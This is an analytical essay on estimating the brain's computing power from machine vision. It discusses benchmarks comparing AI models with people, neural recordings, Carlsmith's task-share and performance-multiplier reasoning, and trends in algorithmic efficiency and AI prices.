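Bowers and colleagues could be right about human vision without changing an estimate of the brain's computing power. A chess program can show how much computing is enough to win even if it doesn't choose moves the way a grandmaster does. Their objection matters to the estimate when a network relies on a feature that works only in the test, like the grass around the cow. The network has then solved an easier problem, and the amount of computing it used is little help in estimating how much the harder one takes.

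### What counts as a fair test?

A machine can also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with its ability. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Chaz Firestone (2020) borrows from linguistics and psychology the distinction between competence, which is what a system is able to do, and performance, which is what it does under particular conditions. A person may miss a tiny change to an adversarial image because their eyesight isn't sharp enough, which is little evidence of how well they recognise objects. Firestone recommends giving the human and the machine similar limits, or adapting the task to each so that it tests the same ability.

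*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Christina Funke and colleagues, 2021) shows that people and machines can seem to differ because the test images were chosen to suit people. Earlier experiments had cropped pictures to the smallest pieces that people could still recognise, then cropped them slightly further. People's recognition dropped sharply, but a machine's did not. When Funke and colleagues instead found the smallest pieces that a network could recognise and cropped those further, its recognition dropped sharply too.

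Time is the limit that matters most for a compute estimate. Geirhos and colleagues' 200-millisecond limit allowed a fair comparison with networks that process a picture in one pass. But in ordinary life people look again, move their eyes and think about what they see. An estimator who wants a machine to match that performance should count all the passes it needs and allow the brain the same number of seconds.

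### Basic perception in 2026

Current AI models can answer questions about pictures, so researchers can test them on much more than naming objects. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading general-purpose models on 55 benchmarks in September. The table compares some scores for the strongest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with published human scores.

| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
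|---|---|---|
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 95.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in 2D | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Reading text | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Understanding documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Mathematics with diagrams | 92.5 | 78.7 |

People most clearly outperform machines at looking and counting, which they do without special training. The human scores come from separate benchmarks that tested different people in different ways, so small differences mean little.

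Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) built *HumanSightBench* to look for such weaknesses. They wrote questions with short answers and kept only those that three people independently answered correctly. They then removed questions that models already answered reliably, which left 2,876. With three attempts at each, GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6 per cent overall and only 27.5 per cent of the counting questions. For one picture containing 106 rings of the same colour, it answered 56, 78 and 121. In another, it mistook a panda hidden in zigzag stripes for a cat twice and a tiger once.

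These scores overstate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Su and colleagues removed the questions models find easy. That helps explain why the same model scores 82.7 on one set of counting tests and 27.5 on another. The human participants could also zoom in on the original images. Still, the models do fail on these questions, even though they use far more computing than an image classifier.

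The gap between machines and people on a task can narrow quickly. *BabyVision* (2026), published in January, tests visual skills that children develop before language. The best model tested scored 49.7 per cent, and adults scored 94.1. By November, *ResVision* (2026) had raised the average score of four models from about 44 to 72 per cent by changing how they resize pictures and inspect details. Much of what had looked like poor vision therefore came from how the models received the picture. The average rose from 42 to 78 per cent on questions about small differences, but only from 40 to 51 per cent on following lines and paths.

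### Turning a gap into a multiplier

An estimator can at least write down a calculation for a few gaps. Carlsmith's factors of 10 for finer pictures and 100 for better generalisation come from ratios of about 7 and 176, respectively. The allowance for more categories is much smaller. The last layer of EfficientNet-B2 multiplies about 1,400 values by a weight for each of 1,000 categories, which takes 1.4 million of the network's billion operations. With 30,000 categories it would take 42 million, so g would be about 1.04.

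The multiplier for finer pictures depends on where one measures the eye's input. Carlsmith counts the ganglion cells, but counting the retina's roughly 100 million light-sensitive cells would give a multiplier of about 670. The ganglion cells are the better choice for an estimate based on the visual cortex, because the cortex receives only what they send.

The 30,000 categories come from the psychologist Irving Biederman, who called the figure "liberal". The calculation assumes that the network's existing features can separate all those categories. If they can't, the earlier layers have to grow as well. People also recognise particular things, such as their own mug and, according to a study Carlsmith cites, about 5,000 faces. Carlsmith doubts that there is a clear line between recognising a house and recognising a house one would like to live in, and without one there is no definite number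 of categories to allow for.

The computation needed for BiT-L's better generalisation is harder to estimate because BiT-L is a bigger network and also learned from more pictures, about 300 million compared with ImageNet's 1.2 million. Running a network takes the same arithmetic however many pictures it has learned from, so some of the improvement may have added nothing to the FLOP/s. The figure of 176 measures the computation BiT-L's designers used, which could be much more than the improvement required.

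Multiplying the three factors gives about 1,300, close to Carlsmith's highest value of 1,000. But multiplying them is valid only if each gap needs its own additional computing. If a larger network both handles finer pictures and generalises better, the product counts some computing twice.

Making a network more robust may not require more FLOP/s. Li and colleagues trained one large network further on pictures with their six distortions. Its score rose from 25 to 67 per cent on pictures covered with stickers, from 45 to 81 per cent on mosaics and from 51 to 94 per cent on bent lines. The network's size didn't change, so it did the same amount of arithmetic for each picture, which suggests that the multiplier for handling those distortions is 1.

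That would be too optimistic as a general rule. Li and colleagues think the network probably learned cues that people don't use, and the 2018 experiments showed that such training can transfer poorly to new distortions. No one can train a network on every possible distortion.

A bigger network may not solve the problem. *KidVis* (2026) tested models on ten kinds of visual task that young children can do, and found that performance did not improve steadily with the number of parameters. Rasheed and colleagues found that letting GPT-6 Astra reason for longer could multiply the cost of an answer by up to 13, sometimes for only a small gain. Letting it use tools, such as marking each object before counting, raised the cost by only 4 to 20 per cent.

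These results make it hard to treat g as a single property of a task. A machine may fail because it has too little computing, was trained on the wrong pictures, receives the image in a poor form, or uses a capable network with a bad procedure. Only the first clearly calls for a larger g. Until some machine has closed the gap, an estimator can't tell which cause is responsible, so a factor of 1,000 is a guess about a machine that doesn't exist yet.

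### Where machines do better than people

Estimators seldom correct for abilities that machines have in excess, although they use g to correct for those that machines lack. ImageNet includes 118 breeds of dog, and even Shankar and colleagues' trained labellers made most of their mistakes on animals. Networks also beat people at recognising objects behind stickers or geometric shapes. GPT-6 Astra scored 86.0 on medical images and questions, compared with a human score of 45.5.

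If people could do without those extra abilities, a smaller network might match them on the rest, and g could be below 1. But the network's extra abilities don't simply make up for the ones it lacks. A classifier that can identify every breed of terrier but can't recognise a chair from below doesn't perform the same task as the visual cortex. By the calculation for categories, removing all 118 dog breeds from the last layer would also reduce EfficientNet-B2's arithmetic by only about 0.02 per cent. Any larger reduction would have to come from the earlier layers, and measuring it would require training smaller networks until one only just matched people on everything else.

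## How much of a region's work does the matched task take up?

A machine that matched people at recognising objects would do only part of the visual cortex's work. Estimating the task share, s, therefore requires both the region's size and the fraction of the region that the task uses. Carlsmith could only guess this fraction, and his values ranged from 1 per cent of V1 to 10 per cent of the whole visual cortex.

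### One region, many functions

Functional estimates fit best with an older view in neuroscience, in which each brain area has one fairly simple job. On this view, V1 detects edges, and V4, a later visual area, picks out colours and curves. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted for Open Philanthropy thought this view was wrong. One of them, Konrad Kording, said that signals that matter to an animal turn up all over the brain. He said that rewards explain more of the activity in the primary motor cortex, the "movement area", than movement does. He still saw some specialisation, since sound affects the auditory cortex more than the visual cortex.

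Carlsmith cites three experiments in which V1 did more than analyse the picture in front of the eye:

- **Movement.** Stringer and colleagues (2018) showed mice ImageNet pictures while the animals moved spontaneously. Running and other movements changed the activity in V1, and the same neurons carried information about both the picture and the movement.
- **Position.** Saleem and colleagues (2017) had mice run along a virtual corridor with identical landmarks in two places. Most V1 neurons responded more strongly to the landmarks in one place than in the other, or responded in only one.
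- **Filling in.** Chong and colleagues (2016) showed people a striped pattern that seemed to rotate because it jumped between orientations. From brain scans of V1, the researchers could reconstruct an orientation in between, which had never appeared on the screen.

A simple image classifier does none of this. V1 also detects the direction of motion and combines the signals from two eyes, which the classifier doesn't do. Kate Storrs, a vision researcher, told Open Philanthropy that naming the main object in a picture is a "tiny portion" of what the visual system can do. She guessed that the brain first works out a three-dimensional scene, with materials, distances and possible actions, and then uses this to recognise objects.

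### Recordings from the whole mouse brain

In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Angelaki, Benson and colleagues (2025) looked for such signals across nearly the whole brain during a single task. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice to watch for a pattern on the left or right of a screen and turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a two-second wait.

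The researchers inserted 699 probes into 279 brain areas. The probes picked up 621,733 signals, some of them from several neurons at once, and 75,708 passed strict tests for coming from a single neuron. The main analysis covered the 201 regions with enough good recordings. For each region, the team tested whether a program could infer what was happening in the trial from the neurons' activity. A second test examined neurons one at a time and held the other variables constant, because some variables are related, such as the side of the pattern and the way the mouse turns, which usually match.

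| What the activity reveals | Regions, by the program (of 201) | Regions, by single neurons (of 201) |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the pattern | 40 | 19 |
| Direction the mouse is about to turn | 172 | 120 |
| Reward or no reward | 198 | 193 |
| Speed of the wheel | 163 | not tested |

The single-neuron test is less sensitive, which explains some of the difference between the columns. An analysis that pooled neurons from all the mice found that 104 regions carried information about which side the pattern was on.

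The visual areas responded first. Activity began to differ between left and right patterns after about 34 milliseconds in the visual relay and about 42 in V1, but only after 100 to 120 milliseconds in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. So the mouse brain has specialised visual areas, but information about choices, movements and rewards is almost everywhere, including in those areas. The International Brain Laboratory's press release, *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time* (2025), presents the map as a challenge to the traditional hierarchical view of how the brain processes information.

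A region may carry a signal without using it. Angelaki and colleagues note that in other researchers' experiments, silencing regions that seemed involved in a decision sometimes had little effect on behaviour. Angelaki's team also could not separate the response to a reward from the activity involved in licking up the water.

The spread of signals could raise or lower a functional estimate. If V1 also deals with movement and reward, recognition takes up less of V1, and the whole-brain estimate rises. But if recognition also uses neurons outside the visual cortex, counting only the visual cortex makes s too small, and the estimate should be lower.

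### How do networks predict neurons?

Carlsmith looked for a better-founded estimate of this share in experiments that use networks to predict the activity of neurons. The retina networks learned directly from recordings of neurons. For the visual cortex, researchers usually take a network that has already learned to recognise objects and run it on the pictures the animal saw. Then, for each neuron, they search for a weighted sum of the values in one layer of the network that reproduces the neuron's responses.

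Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, used 2,560 pictures for this. Their recordings included 168 electrode sites in inferior temporal cortex (IT), the late stage of object recognition that Cadieu and colleagues also studied. They fitted the weights on 90 per cent of the pictures, tested the predictions on the other 10 per cent, and did this ten times.

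As with the retina, studies usually score a model by the percentage of the explainable variance it predicts. Explainable variance is the part of the variation in a neuron's responses that recurs when the animal sees the same pictures again. Some studies instead report a correlation, which is roughly comparable once squared, so a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to 49 per cent of the variance.

In 2014 Yamins and colleagues used a network trained only to categorise objects to predict 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models. The layer below the network's top layer predicted 51.7 per cent of the explainable variance in V4.

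Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, got a similar score for V1. They recorded from 307 neurons and kept the 166 in which at least 15 per cent of the variance was explainable. In these, a network trained to recognise objects predicted 51.6 per cent of the explainable variance, and one trained directly on the recordings predicted 49.8 per cent.

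Other studies also discard many neurons. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* kept 14,504 of the 29,608 neurons recorded in mouse V1 and dropped the rest because they did not respond reliably to the pictures. The choice of neurons can change the score substantially. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* included all 355 of its V1 neurons, and its average correlation of 0.556 corresponds to about 31 per cent of the explainable variance. For neurons that fired more than five times a second, the share was about 48 per cent.

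### Do better vision models predict neurons better?

For several years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted neurons better, but this is no longer true. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that the best predictions of IT improved until networks reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, when they explained about half of the variance. More accurate networks have done worse. On a second set of IT recordings, EVA-02, a 2023 network that beats people on ImageNet, predicted the neurons only about as well as MobileNetV3, from 2019.

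Linsley and colleagues suggest that the newest networks rely on cues that primates don't use, such as backgrounds and watermarks. When they trained networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people consider important, the networks predicted IT significantly better. The decline therefore seems to come from current training methods, and may not be a limit of the approach.

Making networks larger doesn't seem to improve the match to neurons either. Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions, including the EfficientNet-B2 design that Carlsmith used. With more training computation, the networks confused objects in ways that grew steadily closer to how primates confuse them, and the fitted curve approaches a perfect match. But the match to neurons levelled off at 0.48, on a scale where 1 is the best score possible given the noise in the data.

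Models score higher when they are compared with brain scans. A scan measures changes in blood flow, which average over many thousands of neurons, so it hides much of what a single neuron does. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with scans of ten people watching short videos. The best models predicted a person's scans at least as well as another person's scans did. The score also hardly distinguished between models with very different designs and training.

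Höfling and colleagues then tried a stricter test. Each visual area resembles some areas more than others, and this pattern is much the same from person to person. A layer that really matched V1 should resemble each of the other areas as much as V1 does. Even top-ranked models often failed this test. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), which used scans of eight people looking at the same photographs, also concludes that accurate prediction can hide mismatches between a model and the brain.

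### Carlsmith's 7 per cent

In a note to his report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith turns Cadena and colleagues' results into a share of V1:

- About half of the V1 neurons passed the test for inclusion. To be cautious, he assumes that pictures explain none of the activity in the other half.
- In the neurons that passed, the picture explains about 28 per cent of the variance.
- Networks trained on object recognition predict about 50 per cent of that.
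- The share: 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.07, or 7 per cent.

With the unrounded figures (166 ÷ 307, 28.5 per cent and 51.6 per cent), it is 8 per cent.

Carlsmith adapted the method from Bruno Olshausen and David Field (2005), who wanted to show how little neuroscientists understood about V1. They estimated that researchers had recorded from and characterised about 40 per cent of V1's neurons, and conjectured that the standard models could explain 30 to 40 per cent of those neurons' responses in natural conditions. Multiplying the two gives 12 to 16 per cent, which leaves about 85 per cent of V1's function unexplained. Carlsmith calculates that object-recognition networks explain an even smaller share, partly because he counts random variation as unexplained.

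Both calculations measure how much of V1's activity a model can predict, which can be very different from the fraction of V1's computing that goes into a task.

One problem is that a signal can cause a lot of variance but take little computation. Kording pointed out that you can explain half the variance in the activity of your computer's transistors "just by realizing that your computer is turned off at night", but this explains almost none of the computing. Similarly, suppose that every neuron in a brain region fires twice as much when an animal runs. Running might then account for most of the variance, but a program could reproduce the effect with one multiplication per neuron. An intricate calculation that changes only a few spikes would account for hardly any of the variance.

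The same recordings give a more direct reason to doubt the 7 per cent. Cadena and colleagues also tried a much simpler model, a fixed bank of filters that respond to edges, and it predicted 45.6 per cent of the explainable variance. With that score and the unrounded figures for the neurons, Carlsmith's calculation also gives 7 per cent. A bank of edge filters can't name objects, so the result can't be the share of V1 that works on naming objects.

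Untrained networks raise the same difficulty. Gokce and Schrimpf found that ResNets and EfficientNets matched neurons fairly well before any training, when they could not yet recognise anything. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021), which compared networks with scans of human IT, found that trained networks explained 57 per cent more of the explainable variance than untrained ones, and that adjusting the weights given to their features improved the match by a further 124 per cent. Much of a score can therefore come from the fitting. The newest networks also often score lower as they get better at recognising objects, which would be strange if the score measured how much of IT's job a network does.

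Counting random variation as work makes the share too small. Nearly three-quarters of the variance in the neurons that Cadena and colleagues kept did not repeat when the same picture was shown again. Some of that variance reflects other work, such as responses to movement, but some is noise. If all of it were noise, and the discarded neurons did nothing relevant to any task, the share would be 51.6 per cent instead of 8 per cent. The same recordings would then give an estimate for the whole brain more than six times lower.

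A low score may also just mean that the brain uses a different method. Two programs can sort a list of names into the same order through intermediate steps that don't resemble each other. If one program stood for V1 and the other for the network, the score would be close to zero even though both programs did nothing but sort.

### What fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?

Carlsmith's biggest doubt is whether the share means anything. He asks, "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?", a variation on an analogy by Nick Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy. Both a wheelbarrow and a horse's legs help carry loads over the ground, but the legs also balance, climb, turn, jump and kick, and they supply their own power. We could compare the loads carried, the kinds of ground covered or the energy spent, and each comparison would give a different fraction.

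Carlsmith isn't sure it makes sense to say that the exact fraction is hard to determine but must be at least a millionth. He worries that there may be no true fraction, not that it might be as small as a billionth. If there is none, choosing a more cautious bound doesn't make the claim any safer. Comparing an image classifier with the visual cortex could have the same problem.

The objection is serious, but the visual cortex and a classifier have more in common than the legs and the wheelbarrow. Both start from an image, detect edges early on, and later form patterns that help distinguish objects. Carlsmith argues that, if it makes sense to speak of a share at all, the share must be large enough for researchers to have noticed these similarities with scans and electrodes. If only one V1 neuron in 1,000 did anything like what a classifier does, a random sample of 307 would probably contain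 none. Cadena and colleagues could predict part of the activity of about half of the 307 neurons in their sample.

How useful this reply is depends on how low the bound goes. Suppose that V1 has 1 per cent of the brain's neurons, that recognition uses a fraction f of V1, and that full human performance needs 100 times EfficientNet-B2's 10¹⁰ FLOP/s:

whole-brain FLOP/s = 10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ (0.01 × f) = 10¹⁴ ÷ f

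| Fraction of V1 used, f | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10¹⁵ |
| 1% | 10¹⁶ |
| 0.1% | 10¹⁷ |
| One millionth | 10²⁰ |

A lower bound of a millionth of the region's work is therefore too loose to be very useful, even if it is true. A lower bound of a thousandth would be informative. The recordings give it some support, though they show how common the similar features are, not how much computing goes into them.

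### Other ways to define the share

Measuring the share in terms of the brain's resources would at least give it a physical meaning. Carlsmith suggests defining the share as the percentage of spikes, or of the energy used for signalling, that performing the task causes. Drexler's "immediate neural activity" is a similar idea. An experimenter could measure the brain's activity with and without the task and take the difference.

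Deciding which activity belongs to the task would still be hard. In Angelaki and colleagues' recordings, after allowing for the other variables, 0.5 per cent of neurons responded to the side the pattern appeared on and 4 per cent to the mouse's choice. The share is therefore eight times as large if the task is defined as choosing a side rather than seeing which side the pattern is on. Spikes are also a poor guide to FLOP for tasks that don't suit the brain, such as mental arithmetic.

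Another way to define the task's share is by how many fewer neurons the region could have if evolution rebuilt it to do everything except the task. Carlsmith mentions this definition but thinks the number is hard to work out. It would also give the wrong share for a functional estimate whenever tasks have parts in common.

For example, a region might have 100 units and do five tasks. All five use the same 50 units, which detect edges, and each task has ten more units of its own. Dropping one task would save only ten units, or 10 per cent of the region. But a machine built to do that task alone would also need the edge detectors, for a total of 60 units. Dividing 60 by 10 per cent gives 600 units for the region, six times the true number. Dividing 60 by 60 per cent gives the correct answer, 100.

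An image classifier has to detect edges itself, so its share should include every part of the visual cortex that recognition depends on, even the parts that also help with grasping or navigation. Because a neuron can count fully towards more than one task, shares defined this way can add up to far more than 100 per cent, and it matters less that V1 neurons respond to movement as well as pictures. If most of V1's edge detection is necessary for recognising objects, Carlsmith's 1 per cent of V1 and the 7 per cent are both much too low, and the whole-brain totals would fall accordingly.

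Nobody has measured the share defined this way. Researchers would have to find out which neurons are necessary for recognition. Recordings alone aren't enough, because they only show which neurons are active during a task. Kording thinks the only way to find out what vision involves is to build a system that learns all of it. An estimator with such a system could take s directly from the size of the visual cortex, without having to divide it up.

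## Why do functional estimates fall as algorithms improve?

Even if neuroscientists settled the task share, s, and the performance multiplier, g, a functional estimate would still go out of date as algorithms improve, because it depends on how much computing a particular program uses. If a programmer finds a way to do the matched task with a tenth of the arithmetic, the machine needs a tenth of the FLOP/s. The brain hasn't changed, but the estimate for the whole brain also falls tenfold.

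### The same accuracy for less arithmetic

AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in deep learning, has the right label among its top five guesses for about 79 per cent of ImageNet pictures. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the operations that later networks need to reach at least that accuracy. The table uses their counts for 2012 to 2019 and adds DINOv3 ViT-S+, the smaller of the two Meta networks from 2025. The whole-brain totals assume ten pictures per second, g = 100 and s = 0.03 per cent, which is one version of Carlsmith's middle case.

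| Year | Network | Billion operations per picture | Whole brain, FLOP/s | Lowest total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 0.77 | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 2.00 | 6.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2015 | ResNet-50 | 3.86 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2016 | SqueezeNet | 0.36 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2017 | ShuffleNet | 0.14 | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2019 | EfficientNet-B0 | 0.39 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ |
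| 2025 | DINOv3 ViT-S+ | 6.2 | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ |

The totals for individual networks go up as well as down, because most of the designers wanted higher accuracy than AlexNet's. ViT-S+ gets 79.4 per cent of pictures right with its first guess, compared with 58 per cent for AlexNet. The last column can only fall or stay level, because a program that needs less computation remains available once someone has published it. An estimator who always used the network needing the least computation would have reduced the total by a factor of between five and six from 2012 to 2017.

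Hernandez and Brown report a larger fall in the number of operations needed to run a network, 18-fold in five years. Starting from 0.77 billion operations per picture, that implies about 43 million, less than a third of ShuffleNet's count in the table, so their figure presumably refers to a narrower version of ShuffleNet. With that count, the estimate for the whole brain would be 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At ResNet-50's higher accuracy, the number of operations fell tenfold in three and a half years, to EfficientNet-B0's 0.39 billion.

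A network designed today to match AlexNet with as little computation as possible might well need less than ShuffleNet does, so the general-purpose network from 2025 is not evidence that progress has stopped.

### Training costs fell much further

Hernandez and Brown's best-known result is that the computing needed to *train* a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. The computing needed for training depends on the arithmetic per picture and on how many times the network goes through the training pictures, so they split each improvement into those two parts.

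| Network | Gain from fewer passes | Gain from less arithmetic per picture | Total training gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet (second version) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

A functional estimate is for running a finished system, so it falls only when processing each picture takes less arithmetic. EfficientNet-B0 took 44 times less arithmetic than AlexNet to train to the same accuracy. A factor of 22 came from needing four passes through the pictures instead of 90, and the arithmetic needed to label a picture only halved. Dividing a whole-brain estimate by 44 would therefore make it 22 times too low. GoogLeNet took less arithmetic to train than AlexNet but takes more than twice as much to run.

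The 44-fold gain also depends on AlexNet's training schedule. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found faster progress. They fitted a statistical model to the accuracy, training computation and number of training pictures of more than a hundred ImageNet networks. They estimate that better algorithms halve the training computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with an uncertainty range of four to 25 months. The rate depends heavily on the accuracy chosen. For networks that get 60 per cent of pictures right with their first guess, the halving time is 7.7 months. For 88 per cent it is about three weeks, mainly because the model predicts that early designs would have needed enormous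 amounts of computation to reach that accuracy.

Hernandez and Brown suspected that training and running costs fall at broadly similar rates, but they had only two comparisons for running costs.

### Do the savings carry over to human-level vision?

The first table holds g fixed, which assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of arithmetic at human level as at AlexNet's accuracy. If a method saves four-fifths of the arithmetic at AlexNet's accuracy but none at human level, g should rise fivefold and the whole-brain total should not change.

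Some savings come from fitting the network to the target and are weak evidence about harder tasks. Hernandez and Brown got a 2.1-fold gain in training efficiency by shrinking ResNet-50 to a size better suited to AlexNet's accuracy. This required no new technique, because ResNet-50 was larger than it needed to be for that accuracy.

Other savings grow with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model, replaced its improved components with older ones, and measured how much more training it needed. Together, the components they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the historical gain seems to come from two changes that matter more as models grow. One is the move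 from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to Transformers, which compare all the words in a passage. The other is a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

The Transformer needed about 8 times less training compute than the LSTM to reach an easy standard of prediction and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolation puts the advantage at about 77-fold at 2017 levels of training compute. The two changes together account for 88 per cent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. These figures are for training on language, so they don't give a rate for vision, but they show that a saving measured on a small network may not hold for a much larger one, or the reverse.

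An experiment by Andrej Karpathy, which Erdil and Besiroglu describe, supports the same conclusion. Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and more than halved its errors with modern techniques, using no extra computing. But a miniature version of a modern vision Transformer performed badly when given the same small amount of computing. The best method for a large machine can work poorly on a small one, so we have to check whether g should stay fixed for each new method.

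### Falling prices

The price of using AI has fallen even faster than training costs. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 13 per year. For example, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

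These figures are prices, which can fall even when the amount of computation stays the same. If a new chip performs the same operations for half the money, or a company cuts its profit margin, the price of an answer falls but the functional estimate doesn't change. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance before competitors catch up, which would help explain why prices fall fastest at first.

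Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They found a smaller overall fall, of five- to tenfold per year. To reduce the effect of competition, they looked at models anyone may download and run, since companies selling access to these can't charge much more than the cost of the hardware. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they were left with about a threefold improvement per year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data.

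An estimate that fell 13-fold each year would shrink by a factor of about 2,200 over three years, while one that fell threefold each year would shrink by a factor of 27. A functional estimate updated using the price trend would therefore be wrong by a factor of about 80.

In image recognition, the dollar cost of training has also fallen more than the amount of arithmetic required. Hernandez and Brown report that entrants in a public contest cut the dollar cost of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy by a factor of 184, while the largest reduction in FLOP was a factor of ten. Cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips accounted for much of the remaining savings.

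Even the threefold figure may overstate the progress in methods. A developer can use more computation in training to get a model that needs less to run, by training a small model for longer than usual or by having it imitate a large one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting the computation needed to run a model tenfold in this way takes ten to 100 times as much training. A functional estimate counts only the computation needed to run the model, so it can fall because a company trained a model for longer, without any new idea.

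### Compressed networks

Engineers can also shrink a network after training it. Pruning removes the connections that contribute least to the output. In distillation, a small network learns to copy the outputs of a large one, which often works better than training the small network on the original labels alone. Carlsmith's report for Coefficient Giving cites a 2018 compression tool from Google that produced an image classifier 22 times smaller than Inception v3, a standard one, with a loss of up to 7 per cent in accuracy. He doubted that EfficientNet-B2 could be shrunk as much, because Tan and Le had already designed it to use little arithmetic.

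Shrinking a network doesn't necessarily reduce its computation by the same factor. Size usually means the number of weights, and a convolutional network uses each weight at many positions in the picture. AlexNet has 60 million weights, according to *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019). SqueezeNet matches its accuracy with about a fiftieth as many weights but still needs nearly half as much arithmetic.

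Compression has gone furthest in models of neurons. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) built a large network that predicts how neurons in a macaque's V4 respond to any picture. They then compressed it into models with thousands of times fewer weights that predicted the responses about as well. This suggests that the size of the networks researchers normally use to predict neurons is a poor guide to how complicated the neurons' behaviour is.

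That is a reason to distrust the high estimates for the retina, which came from networks nobody had tried to compress. It doesn't directly lower the estimates from image classifiers, since predicting the activity of some V4 neurons is a different task from recognising a chair. Estimating the computation in a whole visual area from compact models would also require knowing how much of the models' arithmetic neighbouring neurons could share.

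### Moravec's chess comparison today

Moravec's comparison between Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov gives a very different answer with a modern program. Chess programs that anyone can download now beat every human player while running on a laptop. One core of a laptop's processor executes roughly ten billion instructions per second, assuming about three billion cycles per second and three instructions per cycle. Keeping Moravec's guess that Kasparov could apply one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, the sum is:

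- The machine: 10¹⁰ instructions per second.
- The brain: 10¹⁰ × 30 = 3 × 10¹¹ instructions per second.

Moravec's own total was 10¹⁴, about 300 times the new figure. By his reasoning, the new figure is still too high, because the program on the laptop is much stronger than any world champion and could presumably match one on a slower machine. The new figure is already hard to reconcile with his estimate of a billion instructions per second for each retina. Together they imply that the whole brain has the computing power of 300 retinas, but even with the corrected measurements it is about 6,000 times a retina's size.

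To keep his estimate of 10¹⁴, Moravec would have to say that Kasparov applied one ten-thousandth of his brainpower to chess. But the only new information is that people have learned to write better chess programs, which is no reason to change the fraction Kasparov used in 1997.

Such a program fits on a laptop because processors are faster, but processor speed doesn't affect this calculation, which counts instructions. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2022 study by Tom Adamczewski, which found that hardware contributed about twice as much as software to the historical improvement in chess programs. Software improvements still lowered the estimate several hundredfold, on these round figures.

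Carlsmith thinks board games, like mental arithmetic, are poor measures of the brain's computing power in any case, because natural selection did not shape the brain to do either.

### Harder standards push the other way

Published estimates have not fallen steadily, because the people making them seldom keep to the same standard. When networks became good at ImageNet, researchers began testing them on odd angles, distorted pictures, and counting and finding objects in a scene. Each new weakness they find is a reason to raise g or to start from a bigger network.

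Switching to newer, more accurate networks can easily raise the estimate by more than efficiency gains lower it. Someone who always used a leading classifier of the day and set g to 1 would have gone from 0.77 billion operations with AlexNet in 2012 to 172 billion with DINOv3 ViT-H+ in 2025. With s unchanged, their whole-brain estimate would have risen more than 200-fold, even though the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell over the same period. The choice of network matters even more in *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, where Zarncke's method gives 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with CoAtNet-7 and 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s with ShuffleNet.

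Language models show the same two trends. While the price of reaching a fixed score fell, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold per year, because the models were bigger and reasoned at greater length. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds a related pattern in training. The best models improved mainly because developers used more computing, nearly 5,000 times as much over the period studied. Better techniques mattered much more for the smallest models that reach a given score.

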